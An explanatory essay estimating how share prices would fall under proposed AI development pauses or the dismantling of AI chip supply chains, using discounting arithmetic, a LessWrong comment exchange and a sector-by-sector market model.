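# How financial markets would react to an AI development pause or the dismantling of AI compute

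## What would be announced, and what a share price measures

In an AI development pause, governments would enforce a temporary halt, or near-halt, to work on the most capable AI systems. To dismantle AI compute, they would go further and destroy or shut down the advanced chips that train and run AI models, the factories that make the chips, and the machines those factories need. Both ideas come mainly from people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, and who think companies are on course to build it before anyone knows how to control it.

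Either measure would also take away profits that investors are counting on. How far share prices fell after a government announcement, and whose fell most, would depend heavily on how long investors expected the measure to last. A halt they expected to end within a year would cost them far less than one they expected to last longer than the companies they own.

### The measures, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

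The mildest measure is a voluntary slowdown by AI companies, which requires no government action. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made commitments towards slower development, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A company that slows down voluntarily can also decide to speed up again, and it has a reason to do so once a rival catches up. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considers an agreement among the leading companies to stop together. Such a pause could last only as long as their joint lead over the next competitor, which is two months in one of his examples and six months in another.

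Some proposals would bring in the government but leave development running. The think tank IFP favours a conditional rule: if the automation of AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies get incentives to move chips and staff to safer work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest quotas. A company might have to spend 70 percent of its computing power on inference for outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. (Inference means running a finished model for its users, as opposed to training, the computing work that produces a new one.)

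The simplest option Lifland and colleagues describe is a temporary enforced pause, in which companies put all their computing power into inference and none into training. They regard this as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and they think the US government could order it today with essentially no preparation. They wrote this in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. During such a pause, companies would keep selling their existing models and the data centres would stay busy, but shareholders would lose the next models.

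Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a temporary pause. AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, set it out in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, which Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) follows year by year, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. Both countries declare their chips, send inspectors to each other's data centres and halt all new training, while existing models keep working. Research restarts in 2030, in public view. Both governments limit how capable models may be and raise that limit at the same rate, as Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and the climb to superintelligence doesn't resume until 2040.

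Parts of this would please an investor. In the scenario, the world builds enormous amounts of new computing power during the 2030s, and the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. But an investor on the day of the announcement would not know that training restarts in 2030. Even sympathetic accounts differ on the length of the pause, which Semafor describes as "a couple of years". The later data centres could also be destroyed. China builds its new ones in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces, on the understanding that if the deal collapses, the owners will wreck the chips before the other side can seize them. An investor would therefore face some risk of losing the hardware even under a plan that includes a restart.

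Plan S, the same group's alternative, is a near-complete halt of unspecified length. In Hamamoto's account, a new American president seeks a global moratorium, China agrees, and governments ban research into better algorithms. Existing data centres stay open, and because they no longer train anything, the capacity for serving users roughly doubles. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and prefers Plan A largely because it doubts that a full stop would hold. An unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario quotes the group's view that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Alexander cites arms control as a precedent. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, with the last lapsing in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The risk of collapse that worries safety researchers should reassure shareholders,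 who would want the halt to fail.

Dismantling compute is the hardest measure to undo. In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed that governments get rid of AI chips and the industry that produces them. Most of the chips sit in data centres, which are difficult to hide because they need so much power and cooling. The most advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel trail it by perhaps a few years, and China's SMIC by more. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, with optics from the German firm Zeiss.

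The chain is this narrow because the skills are so hard to copy. No single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip; the knowledge is spread across the whole workforce. Chinese industrial espionage has succeeded in other industries but failed in this one. Krueger thinks this narrowness makes his proposal practical. The crucial firms all operate in the United States or in places friendly to it, so a handful of governments could close them. The US senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres, but Krueger goes well beyond that because he would also remove what already exists.

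Krueger wants an international commitment centred on the United States and China, with each country able to check on the others. Governments could buy out the companies and buy back stray chips from anyone who hands them in, perhaps at a generous mark-up. He names no price for the buyouts, though shareholders' losses would depend mostly on it. They would lose little if they were paid last month's market value, but almost all of their investment if they were paid the scrap value of a factory. He would also add programmes to stop anyone from restarting the industry, which might involve monitoring its former workers.

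### Lifting a ban and rebuilding a factory

A return to normal after any of these measures depends on two delays. Policy reversal is the wait for governments to lift the measure, and physical recovery is the time engineers need to rebuild whatever governments destroyed. A short pause requires almost no physical recovery, because the chips are still in place and running, and companies can resume training as soon as the order lapses. After dismantling, a new government could repeal the ban within a day, but companies could not resume training until engineers had rebuilt the hardware.

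In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where participants also debated how far shares would fall under each measure, one commenter guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. That assumed governments would also destroy the equipment for making lithography machines and disperse the engineering teams. The commenter gave no calculation, but a recovery of many years is plausible because no individual holds all of the industry's knowledge.

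| Measure | Who could reverse it | Physical recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary slowdown | Any company, on its own | None |
| Temporary enforced pause | The government that ordered it | Very little |
| Plan A | The US and China together, or either one by walking out | Very little, unless the two sides destroy their chips as the deal ends |
| Plan S | The same governments, with no date agreed | Very little at first, more as chips wear out |
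| Compute dismantling | The governments that agreed to it | Perhaps 10 to 20 years |

Plan S would begin as a pause but become a slow dismantling if factories stopped replacing AI chips, which mostly fail after about five years of use, as the same commenter understands it. A government that lifts a pause benefits within months, but one that lifts a ban on chip factories may wait fifteen years, and few politicians will put effort into a benefit that distant. Investors therefore have reason to think that dismantling would take longer to repair than a pause and be less likely to end.

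It is also uncertain how widely the damage would spread. Krueger expects consumers to miss little apart from AI itself, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined a 2040 in which people had "learned to live without computers". These two outcomes would affect companies outside the AI industry very differently.

### What a share price measures

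A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Its price is what investors will pay today for all the profits they expect, with the later ones marked down, because money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money now and may not arrive at all. The yearly rate of the markdown is the discount rate, which for shares includes a premium for risk. Written out, with *r* for the discount rate:

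price = (profit in year 1) / (1 + *r*) + (profit in year 2) / (1 + *r*)² + (profit in year 3) / (1 + *r*)³ + …

If profits grow at a steady rate *g*, lower than *r*, and the company pays them out to shareholders, this infinite sum equals year 1's profit divided by (*r* − *g*).

If investors expect a company to earn $4 a share next year, expect that profit to grow 6 percent a year afterward, and use a discount rate of 10 percent, the share price is 4 / (0.10 − 0.06), or $100. Only about $17 of that comes from the first five years of profits. The other $83 comes from later profits, which is why a company can be worth a lot while earning little. If a halt to AI development that investors expect to be permanent cuts the expected growth rate to 2 percent, the price falls to 4 / (0.10 − 0.02), or $50. This can happen before the company loses any customers, and while investors still expect it to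 earn $4 a share next year.

The price would fall by the full $50 on the announcement only if the halt came as a complete surprise. Suppose instead that investors had already given it a 10 percent chance. They would then have paid 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $50 = $95 for the share, so the announcement would lower the price by $45, or 90 percent of the full loss. The other $5 would have been lost earlier, perhaps over months and without making headlines, and traders would say it was already priced in. More generally, if investors put the chance at *p*, the price falls on the news by only 1 − *p* of the full loss. Economists call the price change caused by the news the announcement effect.

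The same arithmetic applies to news that only changes the probability of a halt. If a summit raises that probability from 10 to 40 percent, the share falls from $95 to $80. If governments rule out a halt for good, it rises to $100. News of a real pause would probably reach the market in stages, through leaked drafts, a proposal, an acceptance and then a vote. The share price could therefore fall only slightly on the day of signature, because most of the drop had already happened.

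Nobody can observe the market's estimate of *p* directly. According to Hamamoto, five of the people behind *AI 2040* put the probability of something like Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent. If investors agreed, 85 to 97 percent of the loss would still lie ahead. Investors may well have thought it less likely than that in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan was worth recommending even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

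Investors can price in rapid growth just as they can price in a ban, and then merely good results count as bad news. *AI stocks could crash*, an older essay, argues that AI revenues would not have to shrink to trigger a sell-off; failing to double in a year could be enough. A pause could likewise trigger a sell-off without reducing anyone's current sales.

Share prices do not follow the formula exactly. On Monday 23 February 2026, shares in several large companies dropped after Citrini Research, a financial newsletter, published a hypothetical scenario in which AI causes a financial crisis. IBM lost 13 percent, its worst day since 2000, and Mastercard lost 5.7 percent. Arender (2026), in *Bearish blog post batters the market*, says only that the post "seemingly" caused the sell-off. If it did, investors sold because of a scenario that contained no new facts about these companies' profits.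 Either the scenario made them consider a danger they had neglected, or they sold because they expected others to sell. The second possibility matters for a pause, because prices could then fall by more than a sober estimate of lost profits would justify.

### How much of the market rests on AI

By 18 September 2026, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, had risen 11 percent that year, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 13 percent, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips and the most valuable company in the world, was up 18 percent, and its rival AMD was up 155 percent.

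Both indices weight companies by their market value, so the largest companies affect them most. If a company makes up 8 percent of an index and its shares halve, the index loses 4 percent even if no other share moves. Anyone who owns an ordinary index fund therefore has a sizeable investment in AI, whether or not they intended to. A single percentage for AI's share of the market is harder to defend, because it depends on which companies are counted. Analysts told ABC News that the gains had spread to the construction firms that build data centres and to the manufacturers that supply those firms with equipment. A pause that stopped new data centres would affect these companies too.

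The wider economy also depends on AI. ABC News cites an August 2026 estimate by the bank ING that AI investment accounted for roughly a third of US economic growth that year. The estimate measures spending, not share values, but much of that spending is revenue for the companies whose shares have risen. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy report published at Vanderbilt University in March, warns that the economy relies so heavily on AI investment, much of it opaquely financed, that a market correction could resemble 2008 more than the end of the dot-com boom. The report describes a correction that could happen without a government order, but an announced halt would affect the same borrowers and lenders, possibly in a single morning.

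## How the chance of a restart sets the size of the fall

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about superintelligence. In the comments, a few readers argued about whether Plan A or compute dismantling would hurt investors more. Their exchange is short and all its figures are guesses, but they are specific enough to put into formulas that show how much each one matters.

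### The exchange on LessWrong

The discussion began when a commenter, called the proposer below, asked why the United States and China wouldn't simply dismantle the compute supply chain if they had the will to make a deal like Plan A. The proposer expected dismantling to cause "a huge stock market crash" but doubted that it would be more than twice as large as the crash from Plan A, reasoning that Plan A would already stop all the growth that investors had priced in.

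In the previous section's example, half of the $100 share price depended on fast growth, so a permanent halt to AI development took the price down to $50. If governments then demolished the company's factories and paid no compensation, shareholders would lose the other $50 as well. Their total loss from dismantling would be $100, exactly twice the loss from the halt. That multiple would be lower if growth made up more than half of the price, as it does for many AI companies, and compensation would reduce it further.

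Someone replied that Plan A would take away much less than this, because it only postpones the growth. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. The proposer hoped that dismantling would delay it for about a century, by which time the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now. The respondent argued that if AI brings almost unlimited growth, a delay of 100 years must be more than twice as bad as a delay of 10. This would be false only if investors were so impatient that a ten-year wait already removed most of the value. Low real interest rates (after inflation) suggest that they are more patient than that. The respondent added that the economy would also grow quickly during Plan A's ten years.

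The proposer accepted this but argued that Plan A opens with a temporary full shutdown, and that on the day of the announcement nobody could know how much progress governments would allow later. Investors would see a substantial chance that the pause would never end, or that governments would reverse AI progress in some other way. They would also dislike the plan to put data centres in Mongolia under the threat of Chinese bombing. The proposer now guessed that Plan A's crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as the crash from full dismantling, which would still make it a serious political obstacle. On this estimate, the crash from dismantling would be 2 to 3.3 times as large as Plan A's, so the proposer's original upper limit of 2 was now the lower limit.

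The last reply pointed out that investors would also see a big chance of the pause ending almost at once, with progress continuing as before. They would have much less hope of that after an order to destroy the supply chain. If the announcement of Plan A implied a 30 percent chance that governments would destroy all compute, the crash should be at least 30 percent as large as the crash after a definite order. But 30 percent seemed too high, perhaps by a factor of two, which would lower the figure to about 15 percent.

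### What a delay costs

Suppose that all the profits investors expect from advanced AI arrive *T* years late and are otherwise unchanged. If *r* is the discount rate, the fraction of their present value that investors lose is

loss = 1 − e^(−*rT*)

where e is about 2.718. Multiplying by e^(−*rT*) does the same job as dividing by (1 + *r*)^*T*, except that it marks the money down continuously instead of once a year. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a ten-year delay costs 1 − e^(−0.7), or 50 percent.

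The formula gives a fraction, so the comparison between two delays depends only on the discount rate and the length of each delay, not on how much AI growth investors had priced in. The table below includes a 25-year delay, roughly what would result if governments repealed a dismantling order after ten years and companies took another fifteen to rebuild.

| Discount rate | Loss from 10 years | Loss from 25 years | Loss from 100 years | 100-year loss compared with 10-year loss |
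|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 53% | 95% | 3.7 times |
| 7% | 50% | 83% | nearly 100% | 2.0 times |
| 11% | 67% | 94% | nearly 100% | 1.5 times |

The reply is clearly right at a discount rate of 3 percent and clearly wrong at 11 percent. The dividing line is about 6.9 percent, the rate at which money due in ten years is worth half as much as money today. At any lower rate, a century's delay costs more than twice as much as a decade's. The reply's argument from interest rates relies on the same test.

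The disagreement is therefore about which rate investors would use. A real interest rate is what a lender earns, after inflation, on a loan that the borrower is almost certain to repay. It measures how much people want to be paid for waiting, and economists also use it as evidence of how much growth investors expect from AI. Shareholders also want to be paid for risk, since nobody has promised them any profits. American shares have returned roughly 7 percent a year after inflation over the long run, and investors may well demand more from a company whose profits depend on a new technology.

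A share discount rate is better than a riskless rate for predicting share prices, because waiting for a restart adds risk. Over ten years, competitors could catch up, governments could change the terms, and a recession could arrive just as investors needed their money. Using a share discount rate puts the ratio somewhere between 1.5 and 2. A riskless rate would be appropriate if investors knew the restart date and knew that AI companies would then be worth exactly what they are worth today. A low rate also makes more sense for a government adding up the losses to society over several generations, but those losses are different from the fall in the stock market.

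Assuming a 100-year delay also favours the reply. The proposer hoped for a century without superintelligence, but investors may not expect a ban to last that long. If they expected 25 years, dismantling would cost about 2.0 times as much as a ten-year delay at a 3 percent rate, and 1.6 times as much at 7 percent. The proposer's original guess would then be about right even for very patient investors.

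The delay under Plan A is also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 that he considered 2030 "a bit of a long timeline" for the arrival of superintelligence. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, holding it back until 2040 is a twelve-year delay, and the loss at 7 percent rises from 50 to 57 percent.

### Growth during the wait

The formula assumes that shareholders receive nothing extra while they wait. Under Plan A they might receive a good deal, since Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown. If profits during the slowdown made up for 40 percent of the loss from a ten-year delay, then at a 7 percent discount rate investors would lose 30 percent of the value of their AI profits under Plan A instead of 50 percent. Dismantling would then be 3.3 times as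 bad for them as Plan A, instead of twice as bad.

The owners of today's AI companies might not receive these profits. Under Plan A, frontier companies must publish their algorithms, as the *Executive summary* explains, and the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. A company whose main asset is a secret lead would lose that lead even if training restarted on schedule. Governments would also take a large share of the profits through permit fees on compute and robots. In Hamamoto's account, these fees fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035.

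Chipmakers might earn more under Plan A than their shareholders had expected before the deal, as long as governments let them keep the money. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the growth in the world's computing power at about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds back improvements in software.

Forethought presents this build-up as a danger because, if the deal broke down, developers would have far more computing power than before and could make progress much faster. For shareholders, though, faster progress after a restart means a smaller loss. Take a claim on AI profits worth $100 today, with profits growing at 6 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent. If all the profits arrive ten years late, the claim loses $61. If companies instead catch up immediately after a ten-year pause and earn what they would have earned anyway,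 investors lose only the profits from those ten years, which are worth $31 today. An expected catch-up can therefore cut the loss by about half.

### The chance that the pause never ends

A delay has a known end, and the proposer's second argument was that investors would not know whether a pause had one. To include that doubt, let *q* be the chance they give to there being no restart. Let *D* be the loss from dismantling and *d* the loss from a delay alone. The expected loss is then an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

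fall = *q*·*D* + (1 − *q*)·*d*

If investors put *q* at 0.3 and expected a temporary pause to cost them nothing, the fall would be 0.3 × *D*, or 30 percent of the loss from dismantling. But at a 7 percent discount rate, even a two-year delay takes away 13 percent of the value of AI profits. If dismantling takes away practically all of that value, the fall becomes (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.13) × *D*, or about 39 percent of *D*. A ten-year delay takes away about 50 percent of the value, which makes the fall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.50) × *D*, or about 65 percent of *D*.

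| Chance of no restart | Delay costs nothing | Two-year delay, 7% rate | Ten-year delay, 7% rate | Ten-year delay, 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13% | 50% | 27% |
| 15% | 15% | 26% | 58% | 38% |
| 30% | 30% | 39% | 65% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 75% | 64% |

*Size of Plan A's crash, as a percentage of the crash from dismantling.*

Halving *q* from 30 to 15 percent halves the crash only if the delay causes no loss. With a ten-year delay and a 7 percent discount rate, the crash shrinks by only about a ninth, from 65 to 58 percent of *D*, because the delay causes most of the loss. With that delay, the crash would exceed the proposer's 30 to 50 percent range even if every investor were certain of a restart.

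The commenters disagreed about the chance of a restart, but the last column of the table shows that their assumptions lead to similar predictions once the cost of the delay is included. The low interest rates in the first reply and the 15 percent chance in the last one imply a crash 38 percent as large as the one from dismantling. With a 30 percent chance, the figure is 49 percent, and both figures are within the proposer's range.

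Whether to use a delay of two years or ten depends on what investors had been paying for. The "full shutdown" in the exchange stops only new training, and in the scenario research restarts the following year. An investor counting on the next few generations of models would lose a year or two, while one counting on superintelligence would lose ten, and the deal's regulators might never allow it. A share price reflects both kinds of expectation, so the loss from the delay is probably between 13 and 50 percent at the 7 percent rate.

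The value of *q* is harder to defend. One of the scenario's authors told the proposer that governments with the political will for Plan A "very well might also have" the will to dismantle the supply chain. An investor who read that would take the announcement of Plan A as a sign that something worse could follow. But the project's plans are designed to end. The *Executive summary* says that even its authors' preferred versions of Plan S would have governments say from the start that AI progress can resume after several years of planning. Such a public commitment should lower *q*, although a later government could ignore it.

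The commenters also treated two outcomes as one. The proposer worried that governments would never lift the pause, while the last reply was about the chance that they would destroy all compute. In an endless pause, companies could still sell their existing models and factories could still make chips for phones, so shareholders would keep part of their investment. Suppose the 30 percent was made up of a 20 percent chance of an endless pause, with a loss 60 percent as large as from dismantling, and a 10 percent chance of dismantling. The expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 22 percent of *D*.

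If Plan A collapsed and both sides wrecked their data centres, the chip factories would survive and companies would be free to train new models. Losing expensive hardware would hurt the data centres' owners and their shareholders, but the race to replace it might well help Nvidia.

The comparison also depends on how much damage dismantling would do outside the AI industry. The proposer thought there would be little, but the most advanced factories also make the processors in phones and ordinary computers. Suppose dismantling cost investors one and a half times the value of all AI profits. With a 15 percent chance of no restart and a ten-year delay discounted at 7 percent, Plan A's crash would then be about 44 percent of *D*, down from 58 percent. In dollars, it would be larger than before, because investors would still see a 15 percent chance of the wider damage.

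Analysts who use the mixture formula will count the risk of a permanent pause twice if they include it in *q* and also raise the discount rate, *r*, to account for it. The discount rate should cover the ordinary risks of owning AI companies, and *q* should cover the risk that governments never let them restart.

### When "at least 30 percent" is true

The last reply said that a 30 percent chance of destruction should produce at least 30 percent of the crash. Dividing the mixture formula by *D* shows why:

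fall / *D* = *q* + (1 − *q*)·*d* / *D*

If *d* is zero or more, the right-hand side is at least *q*. The claim therefore holds whenever a temporary pause doesn't benefit shareholders.

A temporary pause could raise some companies' share prices, making *d* negative. Suppose the new data centres in Plan A would lift a chipmaker's shares by 20 percent if investors were sure the plan would go as written, and dismantling would make the shares worthless. With a 30 percent chance of dismantling, the shares would fall by 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20, or 16 percent, which is a little over half the minimum fall implied by "at least 30 percent".

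The claim can also fail if investors partly expect a pause before it is announced. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now thinks serious American regulation should come before a deal with China, since it would make the deal more likely. Share prices might then have already fallen by 5 percent of *D* by the time the two governments announced a pause. If Plan A justified a total loss of 30 percent of *D*, prices would fall by only another 25 percent of *D* on the day of the announcement. If the governments instead made a surprise dismantling order that day, prices would fall by 95 percent of *D*. Plan A's crash would therefore be about 26 percent as large, even though investors gave destruction a 30 percent chance.

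The calculations so far assume that governments will carry out any dismantling they order. Investors might have good reasons to doubt this, because the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany would all have to act against some of their most valuable companies, and any of them could back out before the work was finished. Let *s* be the chance that governments go through with the dismantling, and assume for simplicity that shareholders lose nothing if they don't. Shareholders would then lose *s* × *D* on the day the order was announced.

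Doubt about the dismantling order brings its crash closer in size to Plan A's. If *s* is 0.6, the dismantling crash is only 60 percent of its full size, *D*. Plan A's crash, at 30 percent of *D*, would then be half as large, which is the top of the proposer's range. With a 15 percent chance of no restart and an *s* of 0.5, the ratio of Plan A's crash to the dismantling crash is 30 percent, the bottom of the range. If investors lost two years of progress whenever a restart came or a demolition failed, the ratio for *q* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.6 would rise from 50 to 60 percent.

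But as governments closed factories and broke up lithography machines, *s* would rise towards 1 and prices would keep falling. The first day's losses could be similar after either announcement, but a year later the losses could differ widely. After a pause, investors might be buying again because a restart was near, while after dismantling they would have lost their last hope of a reversal once the machines were destroyed.

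### Why a repeal would bring back so little

The proposer also guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, including the time needed to train cutting-edge AI again. That guess assumes a full demolition, down to the equipment for making lithography machines, and that everyone would work at full speed to rebuild. The wait would depend on how thorough the destruction was. If governments destroyed the chips but left the factories alone, manufacturers could start replacing the chips immediately. If governments destroyed only TSMC's factories, Samsung and Intel could keep making somewhat less advanced chips, and the setback would probably be shorter.

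*The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog essay, gives the same range for a different problem. It argues that an emerging superintelligence would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, because it could not easily replace the monopoly in extreme ultraviolet lithography, factories costing $20 billion to $40 billion each, or skills that nobody has fully written down. Engineers would face the same obstacles after dismantling. The agreement between the two figures is only weak support for the range, since both are informal guesses based on the same facts. Engineers rebuilding the industry would at least know that the machines could work, and some of the people who built the originals would still be alive to help.

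Suppose governments finish dismantling AI compute, and a new US president and a new Chinese leader cancel the policy the next day. Companies would still have to wait for factories to be rebuilt. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a ten-year wait would leave AI profits worth about half of what they would have been, and a twenty-year wait about a quarter. If governments had only paused AI development, a repeal the day after the pause began would restore almost all of their value.

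In practice, nobody would know the date of the repeal in advance. One way to deal with this is to suppose that governments have the same chance, *h*, of lifting the measure in every year. A measure with a 10 percent yearly chance of ending would last ten years on average. If companies can restart as soon as it ends, averaging the loss from delay over all the possible end dates gives

loss = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

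With *r* at 7 percent and *h* at 10 percent, the loss is 7/17, or 41 percent. This is less than the 50 percent loss from a fixed ten-year delay because, with discounting, ending the pause early raises the present value by more than ending it equally late lowers it.

After dismantling, companies would have to rebuild before they could earn the same profits. If rebuilding takes fifteen years, the surviving value would be 65 percent lower than after a pause of the same length.

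| Average time before governments lift the measure | Loss from a pause | Loss from dismantling, with 15 years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12% | 69% |
| 10 years | 41% | 79% |
| 30 years | 68% | 89% |

*Share of the value of AI profits lost, at a 7 percent discount rate.*

The three durations roughly match the Iran nuclear deal, the AI Futures Project's guess for Plan S, and the START treaties. Moving from the shortest to the longest makes investors' losses from a pause more than five times as large, but losses from dismantling only about 1.3 times as large, because so much of that damage comes from having to rebuild. Investors would therefore have reason to watch elections and negotiations closely during a pause, but after dismantling they would learn more from engineers' progress on rebuilding.

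A dismantling order would probably also be less likely to be repealed than a pause, since politicians would gain so little from lifting a ban on chip factories. The proposer thought that demolition would prove how serious both governments were, and that countries that had blown up their own lithography machines would be quick to bomb anyone else's secret AI project. The proposer put the chance of spies finding such a project at over 70 percent, so investors could hardly count on one to bring the industry back. If a pause lasted ten years on average and a dismantling order thirty, the losses in the table would be 41 and 89 percent respectively.

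A repeal might not be final. The proposer saw the long rebuilding period as an advantage because it would give governments time to revive the deal, but for investors this adds another risk. If there were a 3 percent chance each year that governments would reimpose the ban, the industry would have a 63 percent chance of completing fifteen years of rebuilding without a new ban. The value left after an immediate repeal would then drop from 35 percent of the original to about 22 percent, even if a new ban did no further damage to the rest of the market.

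The new factories would also need financing. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how regulation could hold back computing, describes advanced chip factories as vulnerable to governments. After governments had destroyed one generation of these factories, lenders might refuse to finance another without a guarantee of compensation. If they refused, rebuilding would take longer than the engineering alone required, and chipmakers' shares might rise only slightly on news of a repeal.

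## A sector-by-sector estimate of the losses

The LessWrong commenters compared two crashes but didn't estimate the size of either. In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI and forecasting, published a model of how a two-year pause would affect share prices. He was worried about his own investments and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. On his median assumptions, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent immediately and is still 17.6 percent below its starting point a year later.

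### The pause McCluskey modelled

In the scenario, after job losses and some alarming accidents, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency restricts every data centre above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. McCluskey doesn't say how the agency would enforce the limits. He assumes only that AI progress slows to a fifth of the pace it would otherwise have had, so the two years produce about five months' worth of progress. Regulators cannot always tell harmless computing from the kind they want to stop, so other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent.

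McCluskey estimates that spending on training would fall by 90 percent. Compute would then become cheaper, and customers would buy more inference, offsetting part of the loss. He expects robotics to carry on almost as before, because he thinks AI is already nearly general enough to run useful robots and the remaining engineering is ordinary.

Throughout 2028, investors expect development to resume in 2030 but have little confidence that governments will allow it to go at full speed. In the median case, AI improves at half the unrestricted rate after development resumes.

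McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040 and interest rates would reach about 11 percent in 2029, compared with 7 percent under a pause. He also assumes that investors are mostly rational, so what they will pay for each dollar of a company's profit changes mainly with their forecasts of growth and interest rates. The exception is a brief overreaction at the start, when some investors sell out of fear and others because their lenders demand repayment. He calls some of these assumptions fairly arbitrary.

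### Which companies lose most

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

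*McCluskey's median case.*

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, lose the largest percentage of their value because so much of it depends on models they haven't trained yet. Chipmakers lose most of their training orders. Hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) would still have income from advertising, shopping and office software, and they would save money on training. The estimated 34 percent fall in their shares may be too pessimistic, since the shares rose in September 2026 when AI executives called for a slowdown. But because hyperscalers are so large, their smaller percentage loss still comes to $7.5 trillion, more than any other sector loses.

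Investors lose $20 trillion on the first day and recover $7.3 trillion of it within a year. More than half of the recovery goes to companies outside AI, which regain nearly all of their losses. Chipmakers regain about an eighth of theirs, and AI labs regain an even smaller share. Early panic therefore causes most of the first-day losses at companies outside AI, but little of the losses at AI companies.

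The total includes the frontier labs, although OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when McCluskey wrote. Leaving them out lowers the immediate fall to 26 percent. A broader definition of an AI company would have a larger effect. The four AI sectors make up 51 percent of the model's index. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.7 percent of the real index in October. In *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, Hoffman (2026) describes a broker's count of 218 companies that made up 62 percent. If AI companies as a group lost 43 percent, as they do in the model, and the rest lost 12 percent, the index would fall 27 percent using Bianco's count and 31 percent using the broker's. The 31 percent estimate is probably too high, since many of the 218 companies are only loosely connected to AI.

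### Why the terms of the restart matter more than its date

McCluskey reran the model with different assumptions, mostly changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% | 9.3 points |
| How much AI's value depends on new training runs | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% | 9.0 points |
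| Yearly growth in available compute | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% | 6.7 points |
| Progress allowed after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% | 5.8 points |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% | 2.1 points |
| How many easy gains from AI remain | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% | 1.3 points |

The two factors that most affect the estimated loss are facts about AI that no government chooses. The index falls 18.9 percent if AI is one technology among several and most of its value comes from using existing models. It falls 35.9 percent if AI is the main source of growth and each advance needs a new training run.

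Governments choose both the length of the pause and the rules that follow it, and the rules matter almost three times as much because most of the lost revenue comes after the pause. In the model's forecasts, the fast-growing part of the AI industry would take in $1.5 trillion in 2028, $3.8 trillion in 2030 and $201 trillion in 2040 without a pause. With a pause, it would take in $0.9 trillion, $1.7 trillion and $26 trillion in those years. Companies would forgo less than $2 trillion during the two-year pause and about $541 trillion over the following eleven years.

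The industry never catches up, because from 2030 onward its revenue grows at only about 65 percent of its no-pause rate. If governments instead removed every restriction in 2030 and growth returned to the original rate, revenue in 2040 would be about $101 trillion, half of the no-pause figure. The pause alone therefore halves revenue in 2040, and the rules that follow divide what remains by almost four.

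In McCluskey's model, governments lift the pause on schedule, but the industry remains slower afterwards. The idea of reversibility in the LessWrong exchange doesn't cover this outcome, because it considers only whether governments lift a pause. Given such an outcome, an investor would have good reason to care more about the draft rules for 2030 than about a rumour that the pause might end a year early.

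The comparison depends on the ranges he chose. Four years is short compared with Plan A, which holds back superintelligence until 2040, or Plan S, which has no end date. In his results, the second year of a pause adds 0.3 points to the fall, while the third and fourth add 0.9 points each. If every further year added 0.9 points, a ten-year pause would bring the fall to about 35 percent, and the length of the pause would matter more than the rules.

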